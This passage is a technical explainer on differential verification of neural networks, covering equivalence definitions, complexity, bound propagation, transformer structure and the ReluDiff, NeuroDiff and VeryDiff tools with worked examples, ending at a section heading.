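# Scaling differential neural network verification from small ReLU networks to transformer fine-tunes

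## Differential verification, transformers and fine-tuning: what the terms mean

Differential verification is a family of methods for proving that two similar neural networks behave alike. The methods compare a network before some change, the *reference model*, with the same network after the change, the *updated model*. They compute a range that provably contains the difference between the two models' outputs for every input in a chosen set. Researchers built these methods for small networks that had been compressed or retrained, because engineers who have checked the original network want those checks to carry over to the new version. Developers want the same when they fine-tune a language model, which means continuing to train a finished model on new examples or feedback. But language models are transformers, which have far more weights than those small networks and contain operations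 that the small networks lack.

### What a verifier proves

Verifying a neural network f means proving that its output f(x) has some property ψ for every input x in a set X, including inputs that no test has tried. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) states the problem in this form and notes that verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an x in X for which f(x) violates ψ. Proving that no counterexample exists proves the property.

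The set X is the *input region*. For an image classifier, it is typically a small box around one picture, in which each pixel may change by up to a fixed amount, and the property is that the predicted class stays the same. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) explains that proofs cover only neighborhoods of known images because nobody can write down the set of all images that show a pedestrian.

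A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question. PyRAT, the tool that Lemesle and colleagues describe, is sound and returns one of four answers: true, false with a counterexample, unknown, or timeout. The tool computes a set that contains every output the network can produce on X, but usually also some outputs it can't produce. If the whole set has the property, the property is proved. If part of the set lacks it, that part may consist only of impossible outputs, so "unknown" is not evidence that the property is false.

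When the result is unknown, verifiers use *branch and bound*. They split the problem into smaller cases, where the computed sets fit more closely, and prove each case. With branch and bound and no time limit, PyRAT is complete for ReLU networks, whose layers alternate between an affine map (multiply by a weight matrix, add a bias) and ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

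### Two definitions of equivalence

The reference model is f₁ and the updated model is f₂. Both take the same kind of input and return a vector of raw scores called *logits*, one for each class or, in a language model, one for each possible next token.

- The models are *ε-equivalent* on X if ‖f₂(x) − f₁(x)‖ < ε for every x in X, in some chosen norm. With the maximum norm, this means that no single output moves by ε or more.
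- The models are *Top-1 equivalent* on X if argmaxᵢ f₁(x)ᵢ = argmaxᵢ f₂(x)ᵢ for every x in X, so that both always pick the same class or token.

Neither ε-equivalence nor Top-1 equivalence implies the other in general. Outputs of (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50) differ by only 0.01 in each place but have different top classes, while (2, 1) and (200, 1) are far apart but have the same top class. However, ε-equivalence in the maximum norm does imply Top-1 equivalence if the reference model's top output exceeds every other by at least 2ε throughout X, because switching to the second model lowers the top output by less than ε and raises any other by less than ε.

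A *difference bound* is a proven range for the updated model's value minus the reference model's value, at the output or at an intermediate layer. If the output difference bound lies strictly between −ε and ε in every coordinate, the two models are ε-equivalent in the maximum norm.

### Why an exact answer is expensive

For ReLU networks, deciding either kind of equivalence is coNP-complete. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) proved this for ε-equivalence in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, and Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved it for Top-1 equivalence in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. Evidence that two networks are not equivalent is easy to check, but unless P = NP, no method can always find such evidence, or rule it out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the networks.

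The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If we know whether each ReLU's input is negative, the network becomes a linear map and the question becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this argument to show that a guessed on-off pattern for the ReLUs is easy to check. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is about 2 × 10²⁵ for 84 ReLUs.

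Clever search cannot always avoid those patterns, because they can encode 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Bollig (2026) gives the construction in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*. For three inputs that are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) equals 0 if all three are 0, and 1 otherwise, so it computes "r₁ or r₂ or r₃". A network that adds up k such clauses can output k exactly when some input satisfies them all, and finding that input is the 3SAT problem. A second expression, ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5, is zero only when r is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero restricts each input to those two values. Teuber and colleagues (2021) extend this hardness result to pairs of networks. They pair the hard network with a copy that has the constraints built in, so that the outputs differ by ε or more only where the hard network meets the constraints.

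These are worst-case results, and the problem can be easier for restricted classes of networks. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that testing whether two ReLU networks compute exactly the same function takes polynomial time with one hidden layer and is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers of two or more. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a polynomial-time test for three-layer networks with a bottleneck and generic weights (weights free of special coincidences).

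A model and its fine-tune are also a special pair because their weights are close, but this doesn't make the worst case easier. For example, the reference model could contain a hard subnetwork whose output is multiplied by a weight of 0, and fine-tuning could change only that weight, to 0.001. The two models would then differ by 0.001 times the subnetwork's output, and deciding whether that difference ever reaches ε is as hard as the original problem. Close weights help in practice, on networks that nobody designed to be hard.

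### Bounding a layer: intervals, lines and zonotopes

Exact answers take a lot of computation, so most verifiers use *bound propagation*, which computes guaranteed ranges for each layer's values from the ranges of the layer before. These methods differ in how much information they keep about how the values depend on one another.

Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and let the layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both lie in [−2, 2]. Their sum is 2x₁, so its true range is also [−2, 2]. **Interval arithmetic** returns [−4, 4] because it keeps only the separate ranges of y₁ and y₂, and so allows both to equal 2 at the same time, which no input achieves. This example comes from Vorobyov and Ilyushin. Lemesle and colleagues give a simpler one, x − x, which is always 0 but which interval arithmetic bounds by [−2, 2] for x in [−1, 1].

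Interval bound propagation applies this arithmetic to whole networks. To get the lower bound of an output, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower bound of its input and each negative weight by the upper bound, and it does the reverse for the upper bound. This takes little more computation than running the network, so *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) uses it inside the training loop. The method is incomplete, and its bounds get looser with depth because each layer loses more of the correlations between values.

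We can see how the other methods handle a nonlinear step by adding one ReLU layer to the example, so that the output is o = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂). The true range of o is [0, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for each ReLU and therefore [0, 4] for the sum.

**Linear bounds** are the idea behind CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. A ReLU neuron is *unstable* if its input can be either negative or positive within the region. For an unstable neuron with input y in [l, u], CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line, u(y − l)/(u − l), joins the ReLU's values at l and u. The lower line is a·y, with any slope a from 0 to 1. Working backward from the output, CROWN replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, until the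 output is bounded by two linear functions of the original input. The extremes of these functions over a box are easy to compute.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is y/2 + 1. Adding the two upper lines gives (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2, which is x₁ + 2 and never exceeds 3. The y₁ and y₂ terms partly cancel, which is not possible with intervals. The lower bound depends on the slope. Slope 0 gives 0, the exact minimum. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the slope is 1 whenever u is at least as large as −l, which here gives 2x₁ and a lower bound of −2. A later variant, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient steps.

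A **zonotope** is the set of points you can reach from a center by adding fixed vectors, the *generators*, each scaled by its own number between −1 and 1. According to Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Girard introduced the idea in 2005 for checking systems that mix discrete and continuous behavior, and Gehr and colleagues first applied it to neural networks in 2018. An affine layer can be applied to a zonotope exactly, by multiplying the center and every generator by the weight matrix and then adding the bias to the center. The range of each coordinate is the center's value plus or minus the sum of the generators' absolute values in that coordinate.

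Only an unstable ReLU needs to be approximated. The standard rule scales the input by λ = u/(u − l), shifts it by −λl/2, and adds a new generator of size −λl/2 to cover the error. In the example, ReLU(y₁) becomes y₁/2 + 1/2 + e₃/2 and ReLU(y₂) becomes y₂/2 + 1/2 + e₄/2, where e₃ and e₄ are new numbers between −1 and 1. Their sum is x₁ + 1 + e₃/2 + e₄/2, with range [−1, 3]. The upper bound is tighter than the one from intervals, but the lower bound is looser, since a sum of ReLUs cannot be negative. PyRAT therefore runs intervals alongside zonotopes and keeps the intersection.

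Now compare the small network with an identical copy of itself. The true difference is 0. Hand calculation gives these ranges when a verifier bounds each copy separately and then subtracts:

| Method | Range of o | Range of the difference of two identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | [0, 2] | 0 |
| Intervals | [0, 4] | [−4, 4] |
| Linear bounds, lower slope 0 | [0, 3] | [−3, 3] |
| Linear bounds, lower slope ½ | [−1, 3] | [−2, 2] |
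| Zonotopes | [−1, 3] | [−2, 2] |

Zonotopes cancel the shared input x₁ in the subtraction, but not the separate generators that each copy's ReLUs add. No method in the table gets close to 0. Teuber and colleagues (2024) say this buildup of independent errors is why early work found it inefficient to join two networks into one and run an ordinary verifier on the result. Differential verification instead starts from a difference of 0 at the input and bounds the difference itself layer by layer. If the update changes the weight of x₁ in y₁ from 1 to 1.1, the difference in y₁ is 0.1·x₁, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Subtracting the two separate intervals would give [−4.1, 4.1].

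### One transformer block

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector xᵢ for each. The sequence of these vectors is the *residual stream*, and every block adds to it. The table follows the form of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, as given in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026). It omits the biases in the attention head.

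| Step | Formula | What a verifier faces |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | LN(x) = g ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + δ) + b, and zᵢ = LN(xᵢ) | division by a quantity that varies with the input |
| Queries, keys, values | qᵢ = W_Q zᵢ, kᵢ = W_K zᵢ, vᵢ = W_V zᵢ | linear maps |
| Attention score | sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_k | product of two varying vectors |
| Softmax | aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ) | exponentials and a division |
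| Weighted sum | hᵢ = W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ | product of varying weights and varying values |
| Residual addition | uᵢ = xᵢ + the sum of hᵢ over all heads | linear |
| MLP and second addition | new xᵢ = uᵢ + W₂ GELU(W₁ LN(uᵢ) + c₁) + c₂ | one curved function per neuron |

Layer normalization recenters each vector and rescales it to a standard size, then applies a learned gain g and bias b. The constant δ only prevents division by zero. The next steps form an *attention head*. Token i's query and token j's key determine the score sᵢⱼ, which sets how much token i attends to token j. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head uses them to average the value vectors. In a language model the sums run only over j ≤ i, so no token attends to later ones. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is an ordinary two-layer network applied to each token separately, and GELU is a smooth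 function similar to ReLU.

GPT-2 small stacks 12 such blocks with 12 heads each. Its token vectors have 768 entries, and its queries and keys have d_k = 64 entries. After the last block, a final normalization and one more matrix turn the last token's vector into logits for the next token.

A ReLU network has only two of these operations, the linear maps and something like the MLP. The scores and the weighted sum each multiply two quantities that depend on the input, and Ataei proves that this makes bounding even a single head over boxes NP-hard when the query varies. The order of operations also differs between models. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) covers encoder models such as BERT, which normalize after each addition instead of before it, and uses ReLU in their MLPs. A bound for one layout must be reworked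 before it applies to the other.

### Kinds of weight change

Every change considered here keeps the architecture and replaces a weight matrix W by W + ΔW. What varies is the shape of ΔW.

*Pruning* sets some weights to zero to make the network smaller or faster. ΔW then equals −W at the pruned positions and 0 elsewhere, unless engineers retrain the network afterward, which usually changes the remaining weights too. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 16 instead of 32. It changes nearly every weight by a small, known amount, which is at most half a grid step if it rounds to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid.

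*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes large models by training relatively few parameters. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, where r is small. The updated weight is W + BA. (Implementations also multiply BA by a fixed scale, which one can fold into B.) For a 768 × 768 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, about 2 percent. Although BA generally changes every entry of W, its low rank limits the directions it acts on. Its output depends on the input only through the input's dot products with the r rows of A, and is always a linear combination of the r columns of B.

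*RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a training procedure and does not determine the shape of ΔW. Usually, people compare pairs of answers from a model, developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. Most versions add a penalty for drifting from the starting model's output probabilities. The penalty is averaged over sampled text, so it does not bound the largest difference on any given input. An RLHF update can change every matrix at full rank, or it can be a LoRA update if developers train B and A instead of W.

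### The gap in size

The networks with exact equivalence proofs are small. Teuber and colleagues (2021) cite two digit classifiers for 64-pixel images, with 84 ReLUs between them, as an example of what an integer-programming verifier handled well. Complete verification of single networks was similarly limited early on. Zhang and colleagues report that Reluplex, a pioneering complete verifier, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, computed bounds for networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Language models have billions of weights. Weight and neuron counts aren't directly comparable, since a neuron in a layer with a thousand inputs has a thousand weights, but language models are much larger by either count.

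The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on its structure, as well as its size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with 4,096 inputs, 262,144 hidden neurons and about a billion weights, using a single graphics processor with 48 GB of memory. That network has one hidden layer and one output, so the bounds pass through a single layer of ReLUs. GPT-2 small has roughly a tenth as many weights, but any bound on its output has to pass through 12 blocks of products, softmaxes and normalizations.

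Researchers have so far applied transformer verifiers to much smaller models or to parts of models. Liu and colleagues tested their verifier on ten transformer-based sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, and describe the field as still at a very early stage. Ataei certifies attention heads in GPT-2 small one at a time. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) says that after a decade of practical progress on feed-forward networks, transformers "remain largely out of reach".

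## How the difference between two ReLU networks is bounded layer by layer

### Two identical networks as a test

As the small example of two identical copies showed, bounding each network separately and subtracting gives a wide range even when the true difference is 0, whether the verifier uses intervals, linear bounds or zonotopes. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tested this in *ReluDiff* by merging two identical copies of a network into one that computes f(x) − f(x), then trying to prove with existing verifiers that its output stays within a small ε of 0. DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier, cannot prove this however long it runs. ReluVal, which splits the input region whenever its bounds are too loose, timed out after several hours. ReluDiff, their tool for comparing networks, proved it in under a second for arbitrarily small ε.

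The merged network has a single input, so both copies receive the same x, but the verifier loses this information at the ReLUs. ReluVal bounds each neuron's value between two linear expressions in the inputs, called a *symbolic interval*. Linear expressions can be subtracted without error, so 2.1x − 2x becomes 0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1] for x in [−1, 1]. But ReLU(2.1x) is not linear on that region, so ReluVal replaces it with the plain range [0, 2.1], and replaces ReLU(2x) with [0, 2]. These ranges no longer depend on x, so subtracting them gives [−2, 2.1], even though the true difference lies in [0, 0.1].

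Later layers multiply errors like this one. Paulsen and colleagues give an example with two hidden layers of two neurons each, where they get f₂ by rounding the weights of f₁ to whole numbers. Computing each network's output range separately and subtracting bounds f₂ − f₁ within [−25.76, 22.93]. Merging the networks narrows this only to [−21.36, 19.13], while ReluDiff gives [−0.53, 6.81].

### The affine step

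At each layer, a differential verifier computes ranges for the values in f₁, the values in f₂, and the difference between them. It pairs each neuron in f₁ with the neuron in the same position in f₂. Both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at 0.

Teuber and colleagues subtract f₂ from f₁, and the formulas below use the same order. A bound of [a, b] on f₁ − f₂ is equivalent to a bound of [−b, −a] on f₂ − f₁.

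Suppose the values entering a layer are v₁ in f₁ and v₂ in f₂, and let d = v₁ − v₂. The layer computes W₁v₁ + b₁ in one network and W₂v₂ + b₂ in the other. Subtracting these, and then subtracting and adding W₁v₂, gives

W₁v₁ + b₁ − W₂v₂ − b₂ = W₁(v₁ − v₂) + (W₁ − W₂)v₂ + (b₁ − b₂),

and so

**new difference = W₁d + (W₁ − W₂)v₂ + (b₁ − b₂).**

This equation is exact. The term W₁d is the difference accumulated in earlier layers, multiplied by this layer's weights. This layer adds the change in its weights times its input values, plus the change in its biases. If fine-tuning leaves a layer unchanged, only W₁d remains.

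Adding and subtracting W₂v₁ instead gives W₂d + (W₁ − W₂)v₁ + (b₁ − b₂). The two forms are equal for any particular input, but a verifier that only has ranges for d, v₁ and v₂ may get slightly different bounds from them.

Pruning can remove whole neurons and leave corresponding layers of the two networks with different widths, so their neurons no longer pair up by position. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) fill each gap with a neuron that always outputs 0, which makes the positions match again. They say earlier differential verifiers could not handle this case, but Paulsen and Wang (2020) had already pointed out in *NeuroDiff* that setting all of a neuron's incoming weights to 0 can represent its removal. SimCert also proves a weaker result than the other tools do, that the difference stays within ε on at least a chosen share of the input region. LoRA and RLHF updates keep every neuron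 in place, so the pairing is immediate.

### The ReLU step

Let p be a neuron's input in f₁ and q the paired neuron's input in f₂, and now let d = p − q. The verifier has a range for d from the affine step and needs one for ReLU(p) − ReLU(q). Since q = p − d, it can write this as

ReLU(p) − ReLU(p − d).

This form helps because it contains d, which is small when the networks are similar, whereas the original form contains two values that may both be large. ReLU never decreases and its slope never exceeds 1, so the result always lies between 0 and d. This is enough to pass the identical-network test in one pass, however many neurons are unstable. With equal weights, the affine step returns a difference of 0 and the ReLU step keeps it at 0 through to the output.

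More precise rules depend on what the verifier can prove about each neuron. Call a neuron *active* if its input is never negative on the region, and *inactive* if its input is never positive. With unstable neurons that makes three states in each network and nine combinations:

| Neuron in f₁ | Neuron in f₂ | ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 |
| active | active | d |
| active | inactive | p |
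| inactive | active | −q |
| unstable | inactive | ReLU(p) |
| inactive | unstable | −ReLU(q) |
| active | unstable | the smaller of p and d |
| unstable | active | the larger of −q and d |
| unstable | unstable | between 0 and d |

Most rows follow by substitution. For example, when p is active and q is unstable, ReLU(p) = p, so ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) is p − q = d if q is positive and p if q is negative. Since q = p − d, q is positive exactly when d < p, so the difference is min(p, d). The next row follows in the same way.

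When both neurons are unstable, subtracting their separate output ranges gives a range from minus the largest q to the largest p. If the inputs p and q both range over [−5, 5] but never differ by more than 0.1, this method gives [−5, 5], even though the outputs can differ only by an amount in [−0.1, 0.1]. For a pair of similar networks, the approximation can be as small as the difference between them, whereas an unstable neuron in a single network always needs an approximation whose size depends on the neuron's whole range.

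### A worked example

Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1], and let

f₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),
f₂ = ReLU(0.98x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

A is the neuron with the plus sign, and B is the neuron with the minus sign. Only x₁'s weight in A changes, dropping from 1 to 0.98.

When each network is bounded separately, A lies in [0, 2] in f₁ and in [0, 1.98] in f₂, and B lies in [0, 1] in both. So f₁ lies in [−1, 2] and f₂ lies in [−1, 1.98]. Subtracting these intervals puts f₁ − f₂ in [−2.98, 3].

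Now take the differential rule. The inputs are equal, so W₁d is 0 in the first layer, and the weight change contributes 0.02x₁ to A and nothing to B. A is active in both networks, so its difference passes through the ReLU unchanged and lies in [0, 0.02]. B is unstable in both networks, but its difference is 0 before the ReLU and therefore 0 after it. The output layer has weights 1 and −1 in both networks, so

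f₁ − f₂ = 0.02x₁ − 0, which lies in [0, 0.02].

That is the exact answer, and about 300 times narrower than the range from separate intervals.

Suppose fine-tuning changes B as well, so that B computes ReLU(0.98x₁ − x₂) in f₂. The difference at B before the ReLU is now also 0.02x₁, but B is unstable in both networks, so the ReLU no longer always preserves it. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both copies of B are on and their difference is 0.02. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, both copies output 0, so their difference is 0. The true range of f₁ − f₂ is still [0, 0.02], but a verifier can only find it by tracking how the differences at A and B depend on each other. ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff handle this case differently.

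### ReluDiff: ranges and input splitting

ReluDiff uses symbolic intervals for both networks and for their difference, but when a neuron is unstable, it usually uses constant bounds instead. In the example, it bounds the difference at B after the ReLU by the constant range [0, 0.02]. The difference at A is 0.02x₁, but B's range has no x₁ term to cancel against it, so the bound on f₁ − f₂ is [−0.02, 0.02]. This is still a good bound, though it no longer shows that the difference is never negative.

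The published ReluDiff algorithm gives a looser bound than necessary when both neurons are unstable and d can have either sign. It ignores the upper end of d's range and uses the neuron's own largest value instead. Paulsen and colleagues note that the smaller of the two is also a valid bound, but they had not proved this when they submitted the paper.

If ReluDiff cannot prove that the output difference is below ε, it tests some concrete inputs for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits one input's interval in two and repeats the pass on each half. Smaller regions help because more neurons stay active or stay inactive across the whole region, and the ranges shrink. In the example, splitting x₁ at 0.5 tightens the combined result from [−0.02, 0.02] to [−0.01, 0.02].

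The choice of which input to split matters a lot. Paulsen and colleagues illustrate this with ReLU(5x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂), for x₁ in [1, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds this expression by [4, 17]. Splitting x₁ doesn't tighten the bound, because ReLU(5x₁) is already active over the whole range. The bound tightens to [5, 16] if x₂ is split at 0, because the other two ReLUs are then stable on each side.

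Single-network verifiers usually cut the input that has the most influence on the output. For a comparison that can be the wrong one, since an input may move both outputs a great deal and their difference hardly at all. ReluDiff estimates the influence on the difference as follows:

1. It works backward from the output of each network to get a range for the gradient with respect to every input. An active ReLU has slope 1, an inactive one has slope 0, and for an unstable one ReluDiff allows anything from 0 to 1.
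2. It subtracts one network's gradient range from the other's, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients.
3. It multiplies the upper end of the result by the width of each input's interval, and cuts the input with the highest score.

In one of the paper's examples, ReluVal's rule scores x₁ at 1.65 and x₂ at 0.5, so it splits the range of x₁. The two networks differ mainly in a weight on x₂, and ReluDiff's rule splits the range of x₂ instead.

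### NeuroDiff: tilted planes and extra variables

Paulsen and Wang saw ReluDiff's use of constant ranges as its main weakness, because replacing an expression with a constant range leaves fewer terms to cancel in later layers. NeuroDiff instead keeps linear expressions through unstable neurons.

For two unstable neurons, ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) is a surface over the plane of possible values of q and d, made up of four flat pieces. ReluDiff encloses the surface between two horizontal planes. NeuroDiff tilts them. If d ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, its bounds are

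upper: u(d − l)/(u − l)
lower: −l(d − u)/(u − l).

The upper plane rises from 0 at d = l to u at d = u, and the lower plane rises from l to 0 over the same range. Both are valid because the true value always lies between 0 and d. When d is known only to lie between two linear expressions, NeuroDiff applies the upper formula to the upper expression and the lower formula to the lower one. It also has tighter planes for when one of the neurons is active.

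For instance, let d = 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ with both inputs in [−2, 2], so that d lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. ReluDiff produces the constant range [−0.4, 0.4], while NeuroDiff produces 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂, plus or minus 0.2. Both have the same total range, but half of NeuroDiff's uncertainty is an expression in the inputs, which can cancel against similar expressions in the next layer.

In the worked example, d at B is 0.02x₁, which is never negative. NeuroDiff therefore uses 0 and d themselves as bounds, so the difference at B lies between 0 and 0.02x₁. Subtracting the difference at B from the difference at A, which is 0.02x₁, puts f₁ − f₂ between 0 and 0.02x₁ and recovers the exact range.

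Most unstable neurons still introduce some error, which later layers can amplify. NeuroDiff therefore introduces a new variable for the difference at some of these neurons. For example, x₃ might stand for ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) at one unstable neuron, with a range that NeuroDiff has proved. In later layers, NeuroDiff treats x₃ as another input. If one path through the network adds 2x₃ to the output and another subtracts 1.5x₃, the two terms combine to 0.5x₃. If the range were used separately on each path, the uncertainties would add up instead of partly cancelling.

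Each of these variables makes the matrices larger, which slows NeuroDiff down because it spends most of its running time multiplying matrices. A new variable may not refer to an older one, because substituting them into one another takes too much computation, so introducing a variable deep in the network eliminates the earlier variables it depends on. NeuroDiff gives priority to the earliest unstable neurons because their errors have the most layers left to grow in. It limits the number of variables to a weighted count of unstable neurons, in which a neuron in layer k counts as 1/k.

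Paulsen and Wang run all the methods on one small example, again with weights rounded to whole numbers. The ranges for f₂ − f₁ are:

| Method | Range |
|---|---|
| Separate symbolic intervals | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| NeuroDiff, tilted planes only | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| NeuroDiff, planes and extra variables | [−1.65, 1.18] |

Most of the gain comes from tracking the difference at all.

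### VeryDiff: zonotopes that share generators

VeryDiff, which Teuber and colleagues built for *Revisiting Differential Verification*, replaces symbolic intervals with zonotopes. A zonotope already gets a new generator at each unstable neuron, and later layers carry it forward. These generators do much the same job as NeuroDiff's extra variables, so VeryDiff doesn't need a separate mechanism.

The tool computes three zonotopes in step: Z₁ for the values in f₁, Z₂ for the values in f₂, and a *differential zonotope* Z_d for the difference. Their generators come in four groups:

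- generators for the input region, which all three zonotopes use
- generators for ReLU errors in f₁, which Z₁ and Z_d use
- generators for ReLU errors in f₂, which Z₂ and Z_d use
- generators for errors made in bounding the difference itself, which only Z_d uses

A shared generator has the same value between −1 and 1 wherever it appears. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that without shared generators, Z_d would be no tighter than the result of subtracting Z₂ from Z₁.

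The affine step carries over directly. VeryDiff computes the new Z_d as W₁Z_d + (W₁ − W₂)Z₂ + (b₁ − b₂). Adding these terms sums the coefficients of shared generators, so those coefficients can cancel.

At a ReLU layer, six of the nine cases need no new generator in Z_d. If both neurons are stable, the result is 0, Z_d, or one network's own zonotope, with the sign given in the table of cases. If one neuron is inactive and the other is unstable, VeryDiff copies the approximation it has already made for the unstable neuron. The other three cases each add a generator.

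When one neuron is active and the other unstable, VeryDiff uses the identity ReLU(p) = p + ReLU(−p). If q is active, then ReLU(p) − q = d + ReLU(−p), where d = p − q. VeryDiff therefore leaves d unchanged and approximates only the correction ReLU(−p), which is zero unless p is negative.

When both neurons are unstable and d ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the new difference is

λd − λl − μ + μe, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = max(−l, u)/2,

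where e is the new number between −1 and 1. Setting e = 1 gives NeuroDiff's upper plane. Setting e = −1 gives a plane parallel to it, because a zonotope can only add a symmetric error to one linear expression. NeuroDiff's lower plane can have a different slope, so for a single neuron it can be tighter. If d is never negative, VeryDiff uses d − μ + μe with μ = u/2, and if d is never positive, it drops d and uses −μ + μe with μ = −l/2.

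In the worked example, d at B is 0.02x₁, with u = 0.02, so the difference after the ReLU becomes 0.02x₁ − 0.01 + 0.01e. Taken alone, this ranges over [−0.02, 0.02], which is worse than ReluDiff's [0, 0.02] for the same neuron. But x₁ here has the same generator as x₁ in the difference at A, and the output subtracts one from the other:

f₁ − f₂ = 0.02x₁ − (0.02x₁ − 0.01 + 0.01e) = 0.01 − 0.01e,

which lies in [0, 0.02]. Hand calculation gives the following ranges for both versions of the example:

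| Method | Only A changed | A and B changed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | [0, 0.02] | [0, 0.02] |
| Separate intervals | [−2.98, 3] | [−2.98, 2.98] |
| Separate zonotopes | [−0.50, 0.52] | [−0.50, 0.51] |
| ReluDiff | [0, 0.02] | [−0.02, 0.02] |
| NeuroDiff | [0, 0.02] | [0, 0.02] |
| VeryDiff | [0, 0.02] | [0, 0.02] |

If the bound is too loose, VeryDiff halves the input region along one dimension. It picks the dimension by estimating, during the forward pass, how much each input affects the output bounds. Teuber and colleagues do not claim that VeryDiff is complete, because it splits only inputs, not neurons.

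Ordinary branch and bound splits on the sign of a single neuron's input, but *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits on the sign of d, which suits differences particularly well. For two unstable neurons, the possible results form two triangles that meet at d = 0: between 0 and d when d is positive, and between d and 0 when it is negative. A single pair of planes around both triangles also encloses many impossible values. After the split, each case has one triangle, which straight lines bound exactly. The paper compares one network on two nearby inputs, not two networks on one input, but the ReLU step is the same, so the split should carry over.

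The rewriting also applies to activation functions other than ReLU. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) extends VeryDiff to compare a GELU network with a copy that replaces GELU with polynomials. This requires bounds on the slope of GELU and on the error of each polynomial.

### Why each network's own ranges still matter

All three tools must compute ranges for f₁ and f₂ as well as for the difference, because the affine step multiplies the weight change by v₂. In the worked example, the input was at most 1, so a weight change of 0.02 added at most 0.02. If x₁ could be as large as 100, the same change could add up to 2. The bound depends on the largest value that the verifier cannot rule out, even if no input produces it. Loose ranges also make stable neurons look unstable, so the verifier approximates them unnecessarily.

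Paulsen and Wang found some direct evidence of this when they gave ReluDiff a better method for bounding the individual networks but kept its difference rules the same. It performed slightly but consistently better. They also measured how the bound grows with the input region, using a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. A single pass of NeuroDiff proved an average ε of 0.20 when each pixel could vary by 3 gray levels out of 255, and 1.30 when it could vary by 8. The region's sides grew by a factor of 2.7 and the bound by a factor of 6.5, although neither network's weights changed.

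Depth makes the dependence stronger, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the networks have no biases, the inputs are no larger than r, and each layer's weight matrix in either network can multiply the largest entry of a vector by at most w, while W₁ − W₂ can multiply it by at most η. After L layers, the bound on each network's values is wᴸr. Layer k adds a new difference of at most η·wᵏ⁻¹r, which the remaining L − k layers multiply by at most wᴸ⁻ᵏ. Each layer therefore contributes at most η·wᴸ⁻¹r to the final difference, and adding the contributions of all L layers gives a bound of L·η·wᴸ⁻¹r.

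With w = 2, η = 0.02, r = 1 and 12 layers, the values are bounded by 4,096 and the difference by about 492. Tracking the difference helps, since its bound is only 12 percent of the value bound, but 492 is still too loose to be useful for a network whose real outputs stay near 10. Symbolic intervals and zonotopes usually give much tighter bounds because they cancel many of the terms that this calculation adds up. However, they still multiply each weight change by a proven range for the values it is applied to, so very wide ranges make the difference bound wide too.

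## What has been proved on small networks

Researchers have tested differential verifiers mainly on three kinds of network. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 networks that advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. Each has 5 inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. MNIST networks recognize handwritten digits from 784 pixels. HAR (human activity recognition) networks use 561 statistics from a phone's motion sensors to tell whether its owner is walking, sitting or lying down. The largest network in these tests is an MNIST classifier with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and about 4 million weights, compared with about 124 million in GPT-2 small.

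### Weights cut to 16 bits

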